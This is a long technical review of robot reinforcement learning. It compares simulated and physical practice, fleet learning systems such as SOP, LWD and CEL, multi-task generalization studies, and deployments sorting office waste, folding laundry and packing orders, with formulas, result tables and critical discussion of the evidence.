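### The case for practising in simulation

Roboticist Kyle Vedder believes that most of this practice should take place in a simulator. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he compares robotics to language models, which first learned by imitation and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning. He argues that robot policies trained by imitation are also unreliable, and that people can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task. Vedder proposes using real-world data to build scenes in a conventional physics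 simulator, letting the policy practise there, and then transferring it back to the robot. He has "a high degree of confidence" that this approach will win.

A simulator would make all four of the operator's jobs much easier. It can restore a scene instantly and report exactly where every object is, so the success check doesn't have to rely on a camera image. Developers can also run many copies at once, and simulated collisions can't injure anyone.

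The main argument for physical practice is that the real world includes effects that the simulator's developers left out. The Push-T result is direct evidence, although those agents wrote control programs by hand and didn't start from data about the real scene, which is what Vedder proposes. Ghasemipour and colleagues measured the gap in the opposite direction, from reality to simulation. A policy trained on their real block-pushing table succeeded about 22% of the time in a simulated version of it. Practice in the simulator, equal to 3% extra episodes, raised this to 59%. They expect similar results when moving from simulation to reality.

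Ultra's torn shipping labels show both a limit and a benefit of simulation. A simulator built from Ultra's laboratory would have contained firmly attached labels, as the laboratory did, so it would not have revealed the problem before the robot reached the customer. Once the engineers knew about the weak glue, they could in principle have simulated it and let the robot practise thousands of grips without tearing any more of the customer's labels.

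## Pooling experience across a fleet

Practice on one robot is slow, even when nobody has to stand beside it. Packing a phone box takes about four minutes including the reset, so 10,000 attempts would take one robot four weeks running nonstop. A fleet of 96 robots can make that many in a working day. The fleet also encounters more variety, because cameras, joints and tables differ slightly between stations.

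Three projects tested fleet learning in 2026, each with more robots than the one before. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot took part in all three, and each project used its two-armed robots.

### One learner for ten robots

In *SOP* ("scalable online post-training"), Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) connected ten robots to a single learner in a data centre. Each robot runs the latest policy and uploads every episode as soon as it ends. The learner adds the episode to a shared replay buffer, keeps updating the policy, and sends out new versions, which usually arrive within seconds or tens of seconds. A robot loads a new version only between episodes, so no episode mixes two policies.

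SOP works with different learning methods. Pan and colleagues ran it with HG-DAgger, which imitates human takeovers, and with RECAP, which trains on recorded actions labelled as better or worse. The learner gives every task an equal share of the training. Within a task, it draws this share of its samples from new experience and the rest from old demonstrations:

$$\omega_{\text{on}} = \frac{\exp(\alpha\,\bar l_{\text{on}})}{\exp(\alpha\,\bar l_{\text{on}}) + \exp(\bar l_{\text{off}})}$$

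Here $\bar l_{\text{on}}$ and $\bar l_{\text{off}}$ are the policy's recent average training errors on the new and old data, and α > 1 favours the new data. The learner keeps the share between 20% and 80% so that it always trains on both.

After three hours of practice with HG-DAgger, one shared policy succeeded in 94% to 98% of attempts at restocking shelves, folding laundry and assembling boxes. Pan and colleagues also compared practice with extra demonstrations, starting from a policy pretrained on half of their data. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice raised it from 57.1% to 80%.

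The experiment measured the effect of fleet size by having one, two or four robots practise shelf restocking. The table also includes total robot time, the number of robots multiplied by the time they needed.

| Robots | Time to reach 80% success | Total robot time | Success after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 minutes | 2.9 hours | 80.5% |
| 2 | 126.5 minutes | 4.2 hours | 88.7% |
| 4 | 71.7 minutes | 4.8 hours | 92.5% |

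Four robots learned 2.4 times as fast as one but used 65% more total robot time to reach the same level, so Pan and colleagues are generous in describing this scaling as near-linear. Some of the time presumably goes to training the network, and extra robots don't shorten that part.

The four robots also finished with fewer failures, 7.5% compared with 19.5%. Pan and colleagues suggest that experience from several stations keeps the policy from adapting to the quirks of one. However, four robots collect four times as much experience in three hours, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity.

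### A value estimate that becomes cautious

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues announced Learning While Deploying (LWD), which keeps SOP's loop but trains the policy with a critic. They had 16 robots practise eight tasks, including brewing tea and mixing cocktails.

The shared record is very mixed. From the same situation, one recorded action may lead to success and another to failure, and a single average hides the difference. LWD therefore learns a distribution. For each state *s*, a value network predicts how the critic's ratings are spread over the action chunks that the record contains for that state:

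$$p_\psi(v \mid s) = P\big(Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = v \;\big|\; \mathbf{a} \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here **a** is an action chunk, *Q* is the critic's rating and $\mathcal{D}$ is the record. The network divides the ratings into 201 bins, the same number as RECAP's value function. RECAP averages over its bins, but LWD takes a quantile, which is the rating that a given share τ of the recorded chunks do not exceed. The critic then learns from the target

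$$y = \mathbf{r}_t + \gamma^{H}\,\mathrm{Quant}_{\tau}\big(V_\psi(s_{t+H})\big)$$

where $V_\psi$ is the predicted distribution, *H* is the length of a chunk (30 actions, or one second), $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the reward during the chunk and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose the packing robot has wedged an item. In 60% of the recordings from this position, the gripper presses down, which the critic rates at 0.2. In the other 40%, it lifts the item, which the critic rates at 0.9. The average is 0.48, a value neither action has. With τ = 0.5 the quantile is 0.2, and with τ = 0.8 it is 0.9. Setting τ high means assuming that the policy will learn to choose the better action.

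LWD lowers τ when the predicted distribution is spread out:

$$\tau(s) = \mathrm{clip}\big(\tau_{\text{base}} - \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(s),\ \tau_{\min},\ \tau_{\max}\big)$$

$\mathcal{H}(s)$ is the entropy of the distribution, scaled to be 0 when all the probability lies in one bin and 1 when it is spread evenly over all of them. The "clip" keeps τ between a minimum and a maximum. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.3, and $\tau_{\text{base}}$ to 0.6 during offline training and 0.9 online. The two sharp peaks in the wedging example have an entropy of about 0.13, so τ is about 0.56 offline and 0.86 online. The value of the position is then 0.2 offline and 0.9 online. If the ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the online τ and the value would both drop to about 0.61.

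LWD's target uses only ratings of recorded actions, so unlike ALOE's target, it doesn't depend on rating actions that rarely appear in the data. But LWD stores human takeovers as ordinary experience, so like RECAP's value function, it can overrate states from which only human operators have recovered.

On long tasks, credit also passes back slowly, by one chunk per update. Wang and colleagues extend the target to span ten chunks when training offline on these tasks. They return to single chunks for online training, because a ten-second stretch would often mix the policy's actions with an operator's.

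### Turning ratings into movements

The policy still has to learn from the critic's ratings. LWD aims for a policy of the form

$$\pi^*(\mathbf{a} \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,\mathbf{a})/\lambda\big)$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is a frozen reference policy trained on demonstrations, and λ controls how far the new policy may depart from it. If the reference policy lifts the wedged item 40% of the time and presses down the other 60%, then with λ = 2, the setting Wang and colleagues chose, the new policy would lift it about 49% of the time. With λ = 0.2 it would do so about 96% of the time, but it would also be more exposed to the critic's errors.

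The policy generates a chunk by flow matching, which moves random numbers in stages along a learned velocity field *f*. The critic rates the finished chunk, and its gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}Q$ shows which small change to the chunk would raise the rating most. Using that gradient directly to train the policy would require tracing its effect back through all the stages, which takes a lot of computation and is unstable.

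LWD uses a method called Q-learning with adjoint matching (QAM). The learner runs the *reference* policy, obtains the critic's gradient for the finished chunk, and carries the gradient back along the path that the reference policy took. This gives a signal $\tilde g_w$ for each stage *w* between 0 (random numbers) and 1 (the finished chunk). The learner then trains the new field separately at each stage by minimising

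$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1 \left\lVert \frac{2\,(f_\theta - f_\beta)}{\sigma_w} + \sigma_w\,\tilde g_w \right\rVert_2^2 dw\right], \qquad \tilde g_1 = -\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}Q(s,\mathbf{a})/\lambda$$

where $f_\theta$ is the new field, $f_\beta$ is the reference field, and $\sigma_w$ is a fixed factor for each stage. For a single path, the error is zero when

$$f_\theta = f_\beta - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_w^2\,\tilde g_w$$

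so the new field equals the old one plus a small push towards chunks with a higher rating. If the critic's gradient indicates that the gripper should be a few millimetres higher, for example, training bends the field upwards at each stage. RECAP can only make recorded movements more or less likely, whereas LWD can adjust a movement beyond what the record contains. The adjustment helps only if the critic is right about movements close to the recorded ones.

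During deployment, the learner updates the part of the policy that generates actions but not the vision and language part. In an eight-hour run with 16 robots, a new episode typically reached the learner in 41 seconds and a new policy reached the robots in 38.

### What four hours of practice added

Each online method ran for four hours on the 16 robots, which produced about 60 robot-hours of experience. Four robots worked on four grocery tasks, such as restocking a freezer, and three robots worked on each of the four long tasks: making tea, making fruit juice, making cocktails and packing shoes. A single policy had to learn all eight tasks.

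| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| LWD, offline training only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LWD, with online practice | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The overall score of 0.95 combines success rates on the grocery tasks with step-by-step ratings on the long tasks. For the long tasks, trained raters gave each step 1 point for a clean success, half a point for a minor flaw or a single retry, and 0 for a failure. A robot that completes five of six steps perfectly but fails the last by spilling the tea scores 0.83. An average of 0.91 on a six-step task could mean that every drink was finished with an occasional retry, or that more than half of the episodes contained a failed step.

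LWD also trained on different data from RECAP and HG-DAgger, which makes the comparison less direct. Wang and colleagues ran both of the other methods themselves. They gave RECAP two rounds of about 60 robot-hours, so it had more new experience than LWD. But LWD's offline training used 652.5 hours of older data, including 128 hours of rollouts from earlier policies and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. RECAP and HG-DAgger trained only on the 337 hours of demonstrations in that data and their own new experience. Even before any online practice, LWD scored 0.88, higher than either of them. Some of its lead must therefore come from the older data or from learning better from it.

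The gain in the overall average from 0.88 to 0.95 best measures what the four hours of practice contributed. On the long tasks, the average rose from 0.79 to 0.91. Estimating a distribution of values seems to matter too, since a version of LWD that estimates a single value reached only 0.78 on those tasks after the same practice. Lowering τ under uncertainty had a smaller and less consistent effect. In offline training, it raised the overall average from 0.84 with a constant τ to 0.88, but lowered the score on three of the eight tasks.

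### Retrieving another robot's success

SOP and LWD both rely on operators to take over when a robot gets into trouble. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a fleet can keep learning without these takeovers. Their approach, Collective Experience Learning (CEL), starts by fine-tuning a VLA on demonstrations for each task and then improving it with HG-DAgger on several robots at once. After that, operators give no more demonstrations or corrections. They only label each episode as a success or failure, reset the scene, and monitor safety.

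The learning algorithm, "failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning" (FERT), stores successful episodes from the whole fleet in a shared buffer. When a robot fails, the learner takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and looks for similar moments in the successful episodes. For example, if one robot tips the lid off a phone box, the search should find recordings in which other robots held the lid in nearly the same position and then closed the box.

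The learner describes each frame by a vector *z*, which combines features of the camera images with the positions of the robot's joints. The distance between the failed stretch and a successful episode is

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\,\min_{p}\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\big\lVert z_i^{\text{fail}} - z_{p_i}^{\text{success}}\big\rVert_2$$

where *M* is the number of frames in the failed stretch and $p_i$ is the successful frame matched to frame *i*. Each match must lie one or two frames after the previous one, so the learner can also recognise a stretch in which the successful robot moved at half the speed. It selects the ten closest episodes and extends each matching stretch by a second in both directions.

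These stretches then receive a higher priority in training. After the *n*th search, the priority of action chunk *i* is

$$w_i^{(n)} = \rho\,w_i^{(n-1)} + u_i^{(n)}$$

Here $u_i^{(n)}$ is the fraction of the chunk that lies inside a retrieved stretch, and ρ = 0.88 makes old priorities fade. Every new chunk starts with a priority of 0.5, which rises to 1.44 if a search retrieves the whole chunk and falls to 0.44 if the search retrieves none of it. The learner samples chunks in proportion to their priority, so it imitates the retrieved chunk more than three times as often as the one that wasn't retrieved. After five such searches in a row, it imitates the retrieved chunk about 16 times as often.

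FERT needs no value function, but its short search window limits what it can learn from a failure. If a bad grip causes a lid to fall ten seconds later, the search finds successful ways of placing the lid but misses the grip. The learner also takes the ten nearest episodes however distant they are, and a poor match raises the priority as much as a good one. If no robot has yet avoided a particular failure, the learner may retrieve actions that have little to do with it.

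Yu and colleagues prove a limited guarantee for one small update. If *J* is the probability of success, then under their assumptions

$$J(\theta_{\text{FERT}}) > J(\theta_{\text{uniform}}) > J(\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting policy and $\theta_{\text{uniform}}$ is the result of imitating all successes equally. Their own experiment shows how much depends on the assumptions, which include that the successes come from the current policy. In a test with 16 robots packing phones, the starting policy succeeded 79.2% of the time. With FERT, success rose to 86.7%. When the learner imitated all successes equally, success *fell* to 64.2%. Deploying robots and copying whatever worked would have made this fleet worse.

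The result was also sensitive to other settings. Sending out a new policy every 100 training steps instead of every 500 lowered success to 75%, and letting old priorities fade faster (ρ = 0.8) lowered it to 70.8%, both below the starting point.

### From 36% to 97%

Yu and colleagues tested each policy on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 trials per robot. The last column gives the result for the largest fleet on each task.

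| Task | SFT | With takeovers | With fleet experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers in a vase | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Fold a T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% (16 robots) |
| Plug in a charger and put away a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Screw a stool together | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Pack a phone and its accessories | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% (96 robots) |
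| Average | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% |

Takeovers reduced the average failure rate from 63.7% to 19%, and fleet experience reduced it to 2.7%, eliminating about six in seven of the remaining failures. This is among the strongest results for learning on physical robots, and testing on other robots makes it more convincing. Still, 118 successes in 120 phone-packing trials are compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.5% to 6%.

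The policies also outperformed six people who did the same tasks by controlling the robots remotely. The operators' success rates on phone packing averaged 75% but ranged from 25% to 95%. The comparison reflects skill with the remote controls, since all six could presumably pack a phone by hand. It still matters for training, because an operator who succeeds only 25% of the time is a poor source of corrections.

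### More robots or more data?

Phone packing gives the clearest picture of how results change with fleet size:

| Robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

Each doubling of the fleet, from four robots up to 64, eliminated between a third and just over half of the remaining failures. Going from 64 to 96 robots reduced failures from six in 120 trials to two, a difference that could be due to chance.

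With four or eight robots, the policy's success rate fell below its initial 79.2%. The smallest fleet ended below its starting point on all five tasks. The drops on flowers and T-shirts could be due to chance, but on the charging task, practice with two robots lowered success from 60% to 40%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet's successes are too few and too similar to cover the situations where the policy fails.

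Training on takeovers from only one robot lowered success at assembling the stool from 63.3% to 1.7%, and at the charging task from 15.8% to 0.8%. Yu and colleagues think the policy may have adapted to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits. With four robots, success at the stool task was 80%, but with 16 it fell back to 63.3%, possibly because operators could no longer watch all the robots closely.

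Yu and colleagues kept practice time per robot fixed, so 96 robots collected about six times as much experience as 16. The scaling results therefore combine two effects. More robots bring more variety in hardware, calibration and surroundings, while more episodes give the learner more successes to copy and more failures to use in its search. Having 16 robots practise six times as long could separate these effects, but neither this project nor SOP reports such an experiment.

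If failures kept halving with each doubling of experience, reducing them from 1.7% to 0.1% would require roughly 16 times as much experience. If only the amount matters, the same 96 robots could collect it in 16 working days. If variety among robots also matters, it might require about 1,500 robots. The collapse of the policies trained on a single robot suggests that variety matters, but does not show how much. The trend may also not continue, since the last failures may be ones for which the buffer holds no useful example.

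### Keeping 96 robots running

In a large fleet, at least one robot is nearly always out of order. During the 96-robot run, which lasted a working day, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average. There were 30 incidents on 22 robots, mostly computing or network trouble such as a full memory, and nine hardware faults in joints, batteries and other parts. Four robots stopped within two minutes of one another and did not return to service.

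If the whole system had to restart after every fault, the share of time left for practice would be

$$A = \frac{1}{1 + N\lambda t}$$

where *N* is the number of robots, λ is the rate of faults per robot and *t* is the time a restart takes. At the fault rate in this run, with restarts of ten minutes, 96 robots would have 68.5% of their time left and 1,024 robots only 16.9%. The system that Yu and colleagues built restarts only the affected robot, and faults cost 1.3% of total robot time.

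Restarting one robot is hazardous because the policy runs on remote servers, so a movement computed before the fault can arrive after the restart, when the arm and objects have moved. The system therefore gives each restarted control process a new identity and discards any action addressed to the old one.

The robots also have to practise independently, so that the slowest doesn't hold up the others. Yu and colleagues replayed the day's records and estimated that the fleet would have collected only a third as many episodes if each policy update had waited for one episode from every robot.

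### What the rival methods had to work with

Yu and colleagues also ran RLT and RECAP from the same starting policies, and CEL beat both on all five tasks. RLT averaged 85% and RECAP 85.8%. These scores are weak evidence of which method learns best from the same experience, because the methods received very different amounts of it. On phone packing, the 96-robot run produced 9,834 episodes. RECAP received 458 new episodes plus the earlier takeover data, and RLT received about 40 episodes from a single robot.

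RLT nevertheless reached 85% on that task, close to the 86.7% that CEL reached with 16 robots. At the pace of the larger run, those 16 robots would have made about 1,600 attempts. An operator was in control for about 40% of RLT's practice, and CEL had no such help. A company with few robots might therefore do better with an operator helping during practice than with a small fleet.

As in the ALOE comparison, the RECAP baseline was a reduced version, with one round of improvement, a smaller value network for each task, and no pretraining with advantage labels. On phone packing it scored 75%, below its starting point. Across the three fleet projects, HG-DAgger did better than RECAP in SOP, tied with it in LWD, and did worse on average in CEL. Because each team adapted its rivals' methods to its own robots, the improvement over the starting policy is more informative than the ranking.

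### The people who remain

CEL removes the need for expert corrections once the starting policy is good enough, but the 96-robot run still took a lot of labour. Its 9,834 episodes took about seven working hours, so an episode ended and needed a label and a reset about every two and a half seconds. If labelling and resetting took 45 seconds of a person's time per episode, that work alone would occupy 18 people. Outside the lunch break, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving on average, and the others were mostly waiting for a reset. People also had to repair the hardware.

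The other results also involved human labour that is easy to overlook. SOP's figures for completed episodes per hour exclude the time people spent resetting the scene. Operators also stood ready to take over in both SOP and LWD. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety.

CEL's labels record only whether the task succeeded, so an episode with a dangerous movement can enter the shared buffer as a success. When other robots later fail at the same step, the search may retrieve that episode, and the learner will then imitate it more often. An operator who noticed the movement could label the episode a failure, but the operators have 96 robots to watch and reset, which leaves them little time to look for such movements.

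## Whether the gains reach new tasks and working sites

The fleet policies in the last section were tested on the same tasks they were trained on. Yu and colleagues tested theirs on robots that had supplied no data, but these were the same model of robot and did the same jobs. At a working site, products, furniture and instructions keep changing. Unless training on the failures a robot has already met also prevents some it hasn't met, every new product will start another round of failures.

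### One task under changed conditions

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied this question in simulation with OpenVLA, an open-source VLA. The simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate. Training varied the object, the look of the table, and the positions of the object and plate.

One version of the policy learned to imitate 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm. Increasing the number of demonstrations to as many as 64,000 did not improve it further. The other version started from 140 demonstrations and then learned by trial and error with PPO, the policy gradient method that Amin and colleagues had found hard to use on recorded robot data. This version received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it.

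| Change from training | Kind of change | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New table | Visual | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Strong image noise | Visual | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| New objects | Semantic | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| New wording of the instruction | Semantic | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| New positions of object and plate | Physical | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| New starting pose of the robot | Physical | 33.9% | 79.7% |
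| Object moved during the attempt | Physical | 28.6% | 74.5% |

The reinforcement learning policy scored higher than the imitation policy in every row, but it also started higher, so the size of the drop is the better measure of robustness. Under visual changes, the two policies lost similar shares of their original success. With the new table, the imitation policy lost 8% of its successes and the reinforcement learning policy lost 10%. Their losses differed more under physical changes. With a new starting pose, the imitation policy lost 57% of its successes and the reinforcement learning policy lost 15%.

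The recordings suggest why. During practice the arm covered a wider area and turned its gripper in more directions than the motion planner did, so it had already been in many of the awkward positions that came up in the tests. It also learned to try again after a failed grasp, while the imitation policy carried on as if the grasp had worked, probably because the planner's demonstrations contained no failed grasps. Practice did not show the robot a similar variety of images beyond the tables it trained on, which fits with it not being especially robust to visual changes.

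For the packing robot, this would mean that practice helps more with unusual carton positions than with unusual lighting. But Liu and colleagues tested only one kind of task, and human demonstrators might have supplied more varied recordings than a motion planner. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the improvement required much more resource-intensive online training. The reinforcement learning policy needed about 400,000 simulated steps to overtake imitation on new objects and tables, more than 12 times the number of actions in HIL-SERL's memory-card practice.

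### Practising many tasks at once

Most of the physical experiments in earlier sections improved one task or a handful. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on up to 144 tasks together and tested whether it also improved at tasks outside that set. All their experiments ran in simulation and started from the π0.5 policy.

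Their main test uses MolmoSpaces, a collection of simulated homes in which the robot has to grasp and lift a named object. Each task is one object in one scene. The smallest practice sets contain a single task, with either a box or a spatula as the object. The larger sets contain 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks, with as many scenes per object as there are objects, so the largest has 12 objects in 12 scenes each. The starting policy succeeded about 30% of the time on every set, so the sets are comparable in difficulty.

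After practice, the policy was tested on the tasks it had practised, on the same objects in eight new scenes each, and on six objects that appeared in none of the practice sets (an atomizer, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a remote control and a wine bottle).

Korniak and colleagues compared three ways of using the same kind of experience:

- Filtered supervised fine-tuning (FSFT) imitates the successful episodes and ignores the rest. This resembles the equal imitation of successes that made the phone-packing fleet worse.
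- Best-of-N sampling (BoN) leaves the policy unchanged and trains a critic. At each decision the policy proposes 32 action chunks, and the robot executes the one the critic rates highest.
- Off-policy generative policy optimization (OGPO) trains the policy itself to produce chunks that the critic rates highly.

OGPO gets around the two obstacles that made PPO unattractive for RECAP. It adds a little randomness to each stage of flow matching, which makes the probability of each stage easy to calculate. It also obtains fresh samples without moving a robot, by taking a recorded situation, letting the policy generate a group of *G* new chunks for it, and rating them with the critic. Each chunk then has the advantage

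$$\hat A_i = Q(s,a_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} Q(s,a_j)$$

where $Q(s,a_i)$ is the critic's rating of chunk $a_i$ in situation *s*. If the ratings average 0.5 and one chunk gets 0.7, its advantage is 0.2, and training makes the refinement steps that led to it more likely. A limit on the size of each update keeps the policy from changing too fast.

In each round, the robot attempted every task 20 times before the learner updated the policy or critic. Ten rounds on 64 tasks come to 12,800 attempts. The two methods with a critic needed 15 rounds on the largest set of tasks, or 43,200 attempts. That is more than four times as many as AgiBot's 96 robots made in their day of packing phones.

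### What carried over to new objects

All three methods improved the robot's performance on the tasks it practised. When it practised several tasks at once, OGPO beat FSFT by 43 to 50 percentage points and BoN beat it by 15 to 21. Separate policies that each practised one task did slightly better on average than a single policy that practised them all. But for 16 tasks, training a shared policy with BoN achieved a similar improvement with about a third of the training updates that 16 separate runs needed.

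Gains on tasks outside the practice set depended on how many tasks the policies had practised. After practice on one task, the policies did little better in new scenes and worse than before on new objects. With more practice tasks, the methods with a critic began to improve performance on both. The largest gains were 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new scenes and 39 for new objects. Given starting rates just below 30%, this implies final rates of about 88% and 68%.

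This is good evidence that fixing observed failures can prevent some unobserved ones. But the robot still fails to lift about a third of unfamiliar objects, so it needs someone nearby.

The kind of variety also mattered. When Korniak and colleagues added more scenes for a single object, OGPO improved in new scenes but hardly exceeded the starting policy on new objects, even after 16 scenes. When they added objects instead, with one scene each, it improved on both new scenes and new objects. A new scene mostly changes what the camera sees, while a new object may need a different grasp. This suggests that a hundred robots packing the same carton in a hundred warehouses would improve the policy less on new products than a smaller fleet packing many kinds of goods.

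The new objects that benefited most tended to resemble those used in practice. Practice on spatulas helped with knives, and practice on boxes helped with bowls. The step from 64 to 144 tasks added soap dispensers and salt and pepper shakers, which are roughly bottle-shaped. BoN's success then rose from 24% to 44% with wine bottles and from 29% to 42% with atomizers. Results for forks and knives did not improve further at that step, perhaps because none of the added objects resembled them.

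A second test used less similar tasks, drawn from LIBERO, a simulated set of manipulation tasks that differ in layout, movements and goals. Korniak and colleagues trained on up to 64 tasks and tested on 25 others. Neither FSFT nor BoN did better than the starting policy on the untrained tasks. Although the experiment left out OGPO, the strongest method, it suggests that the gains extend to a related object but not to a different task.

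Earlier experience didn't speed up later learning either. Korniak and colleagues took a critic trained on 64 tasks and continued training it on new ones. It started well ahead of a critic with no experience, but lost its lead after one round and then fell behind. A fleet's stored experience may therefore give a robot a better start on a new product without reducing the practice it needs to become reliable.

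### Skills that get worse

A network that trains on new tasks can get worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. FSFT showed the most forgetting. After practice on 64 tasks, its success on new objects was 10.6 points lower than before. It also did substantially worse on the LIBERO tasks it hadn't trained on.

FSFT caused the 10.6-point loss partly because it updated the whole VLA. Updating only the part that generates actions reduced the loss to 2.2 points, but performance on the practised tasks also improved far less. OGPO also updated only the action part, so its advantage over FSFT in the main comparison is not due to the critic alone.

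BoN does not change the policy, so removing the critic restores the old behaviour exactly. This is attractive for a working fleet because engineers can undo a bad update. The robot can still perform worse while the critic is in use, because a critic with narrow experience may choose badly among the policy's proposals. In one test on new objects, BoN performed worse than the starting policy after practice with one or four objects, and better only after practice with eight.

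Considering 32 proposals also slows each decision, which took 511 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, compared with 146 for a single proposal. For a physical robot, Korniak and colleagues suggest considering eight proposals, which takes 233 milliseconds and works almost as well.

A good average can hide a serious loss on one type of object. OGPO had the best overall results, but after practice on the largest set it lifted wine bottles only 12% of the time, far below its rate before practice. A warehouse that looked only at the average would install this update and handle bottles worse than before. Developers can catch such losses by testing each update on every type of object they care about, but they can only test objects they have thought of.

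The physical systems in earlier sections guard against forgetting by freezing the large policy, restarting from the pretrained model or mixing in old demonstrations. None of the experiments tested the updated policies on a wide range of unrelated physical tasks, so it is unclear how much the robots forgot.

### A fleet that sorted office waste

Simulation leaves out the people who use a building. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first large attempts to train robots with reinforcement learning at a working site. Google and its sister company Everyday Robots sent 23 one-armed wheeled robots to sort waste in three office buildings. Employees often put cups, cans and wrappers in the wrong bin, and the robots had to move each item to the right one.

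An untrained policy would almost never have sorted anything, so the robots had to start learning outside the offices. The first real-world data came from a script that grasped objects at random and succeeded about 20% of the time. Simulation provided additional data, after a neural network made the simulated images look realistic. The policy then trained on 15 related tasks, from grasping any object to sorting a misplaced one, so that successes on the easy tasks helped it learn the hard ones.

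Most of the real-world practice took place in "robot classrooms", where 20 robots at 20 waste stations produced 540,000 episodes in four months. The offices contributed 32,500 episodes over 14 months, or about 6% of the total. The classrooms produced roughly 60 times as many episodes per day. Waste arrived in the offices only as fast as people threw it away, and the pandemic kept many office workers at home.

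The offices still mattered because they showed what to practise. Many of the arrangements in the bins were likely to occur only once, so the staff rebuilt the most common ones in the classrooms, where the robots could practise them repeatedly. The staff updated these setups from time to time.

Each round of learning lasted about a week. The fleet collected data with a fixed policy, people labelled the images of every episode as sorted or not, and the learner trained a critic on all the data so far. The version that did best in an offline test then went to the robots. To limit damage during this practice, each robot had to keep its arm and base within set areas, a controller stopped any movement that the depth sensors showed would end in a collision, and the robot halted when the force at its wrist exceeded 7 newtons.

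In the classroom tests, the final policy sorted 84% of the misplaced objects across nine difficult arrangements, compared with 67% for a policy trained only in simulation, so real experience eliminated about half of the failures. It also improved sorting in three arrangements with objects absent from training, where the second half of the data produced the biggest improvement. This supports the finding from simulation that enough varied practice helps with unfamiliar objects.

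Moving the robots to another building did no measurable harm by itself. When the staff set up the same arrangement of waste in both places, the robots sorted 92.7% of it in the classrooms and 93% in the offices. But the bins that employees filled were much harder. Herzog and colleagues weighed the misplaced waste before and after the robots' visits:

| Period | Measured visits | Reduction in misplaced waste |
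|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to April 2022 | 15 | 53% |
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 51 | 52% |
| May to August 2022 | 277 | 39% |

The last figure means that if a station contained a kilogram of misplaced waste, about 610 grams stayed in the wrong bins. These figures measure weight, so they aren't directly comparable with the 84% of objects in the classrooms. For example, one piece of packaging too large for the gripper could weigh more than a dozen wrappers.

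The result fell in the last period even though the fleet had more experience by then. More people had returned to the offices, and the robots encountered overflowing bins, spilled liquids and tightly packed objects. The policy may well have improved, but more slowly than the job became harder. In any working fleet, changes in either the policy or the site can lower the success rate, and only repeating a fixed set of tests can separate the two effects.

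### Laundry and packing

More recent deployments use larger policies but a simpler learning method. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence published accounts by two partners that run its models at customers' sites: Weave, whose robots fold clothes in San Francisco laundromats, and the order-packing company Ultra.

Weave compared two versions of π0.6 fine-tuned for laundry, only one of which had Weave's own robot data in its pretraining. That version had 42% fewer sequences of repeated missed grasps per load and needed 50% fewer interventions. The comparison isolates the benefit of the added data well, but Weave does not report the number of loads or a margin of error. Ultra found that adding its own data to pretraining raised the number of items packed per hour.

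Both results show that a partner's data helps that partner's robots with their usual work. They don't show whether laundry data helps a packing robot, or whether Ultra's data prevents failures at a warehouse that supplied none. Ultra reports that π0.6 handles more variations in customers' workflows and recovers in more varied ways from unusual situations, but this is based on its staff's impressions and it gives no figures.

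The robots at these sites don't learn while they work. A fixed policy controls each robot until a problem arises, and then remote staff take over. The system records what the staff do, Physical Intelligence adds the companies' data to the pretraining of its next model, and the partner fine-tunes or receives a version for its task. This is periodic retraining on fleet data, a slower form of the deployment loop. LWD's robots usually received a new policy in under a minute. With periodic retraining, the same failure can recur at every site until the next version arrives, and remote staff have to handle it each time.

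Ultra's 96.4% autonomy figure comes from this kind of system. Like π\*0.6's long runs, it shows that a robot can keep working for hours, but one shift gives little idea of how much performance varies from day to day.

The robot maker Humanoid argues that imitation won't make robots reliable enough for industry. Its June 2026 technical report, *KinetIQ Ascend*, sets a target of 99.9% success at human speed or faster, and states that a policy trained on demonstrations "never learns the cost of failure". The company's robots therefore practise with reinforcement learning. Humanoid believes this is the first published case of reinforcement learning from camera images on production humanoids under deployment conditions.

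That is a company's description of its own work, and the 99.9% is a goal, not a result. Extended reinforcement learning can also introduce new faults, such as the drifting robot arm shown in an image in The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026).

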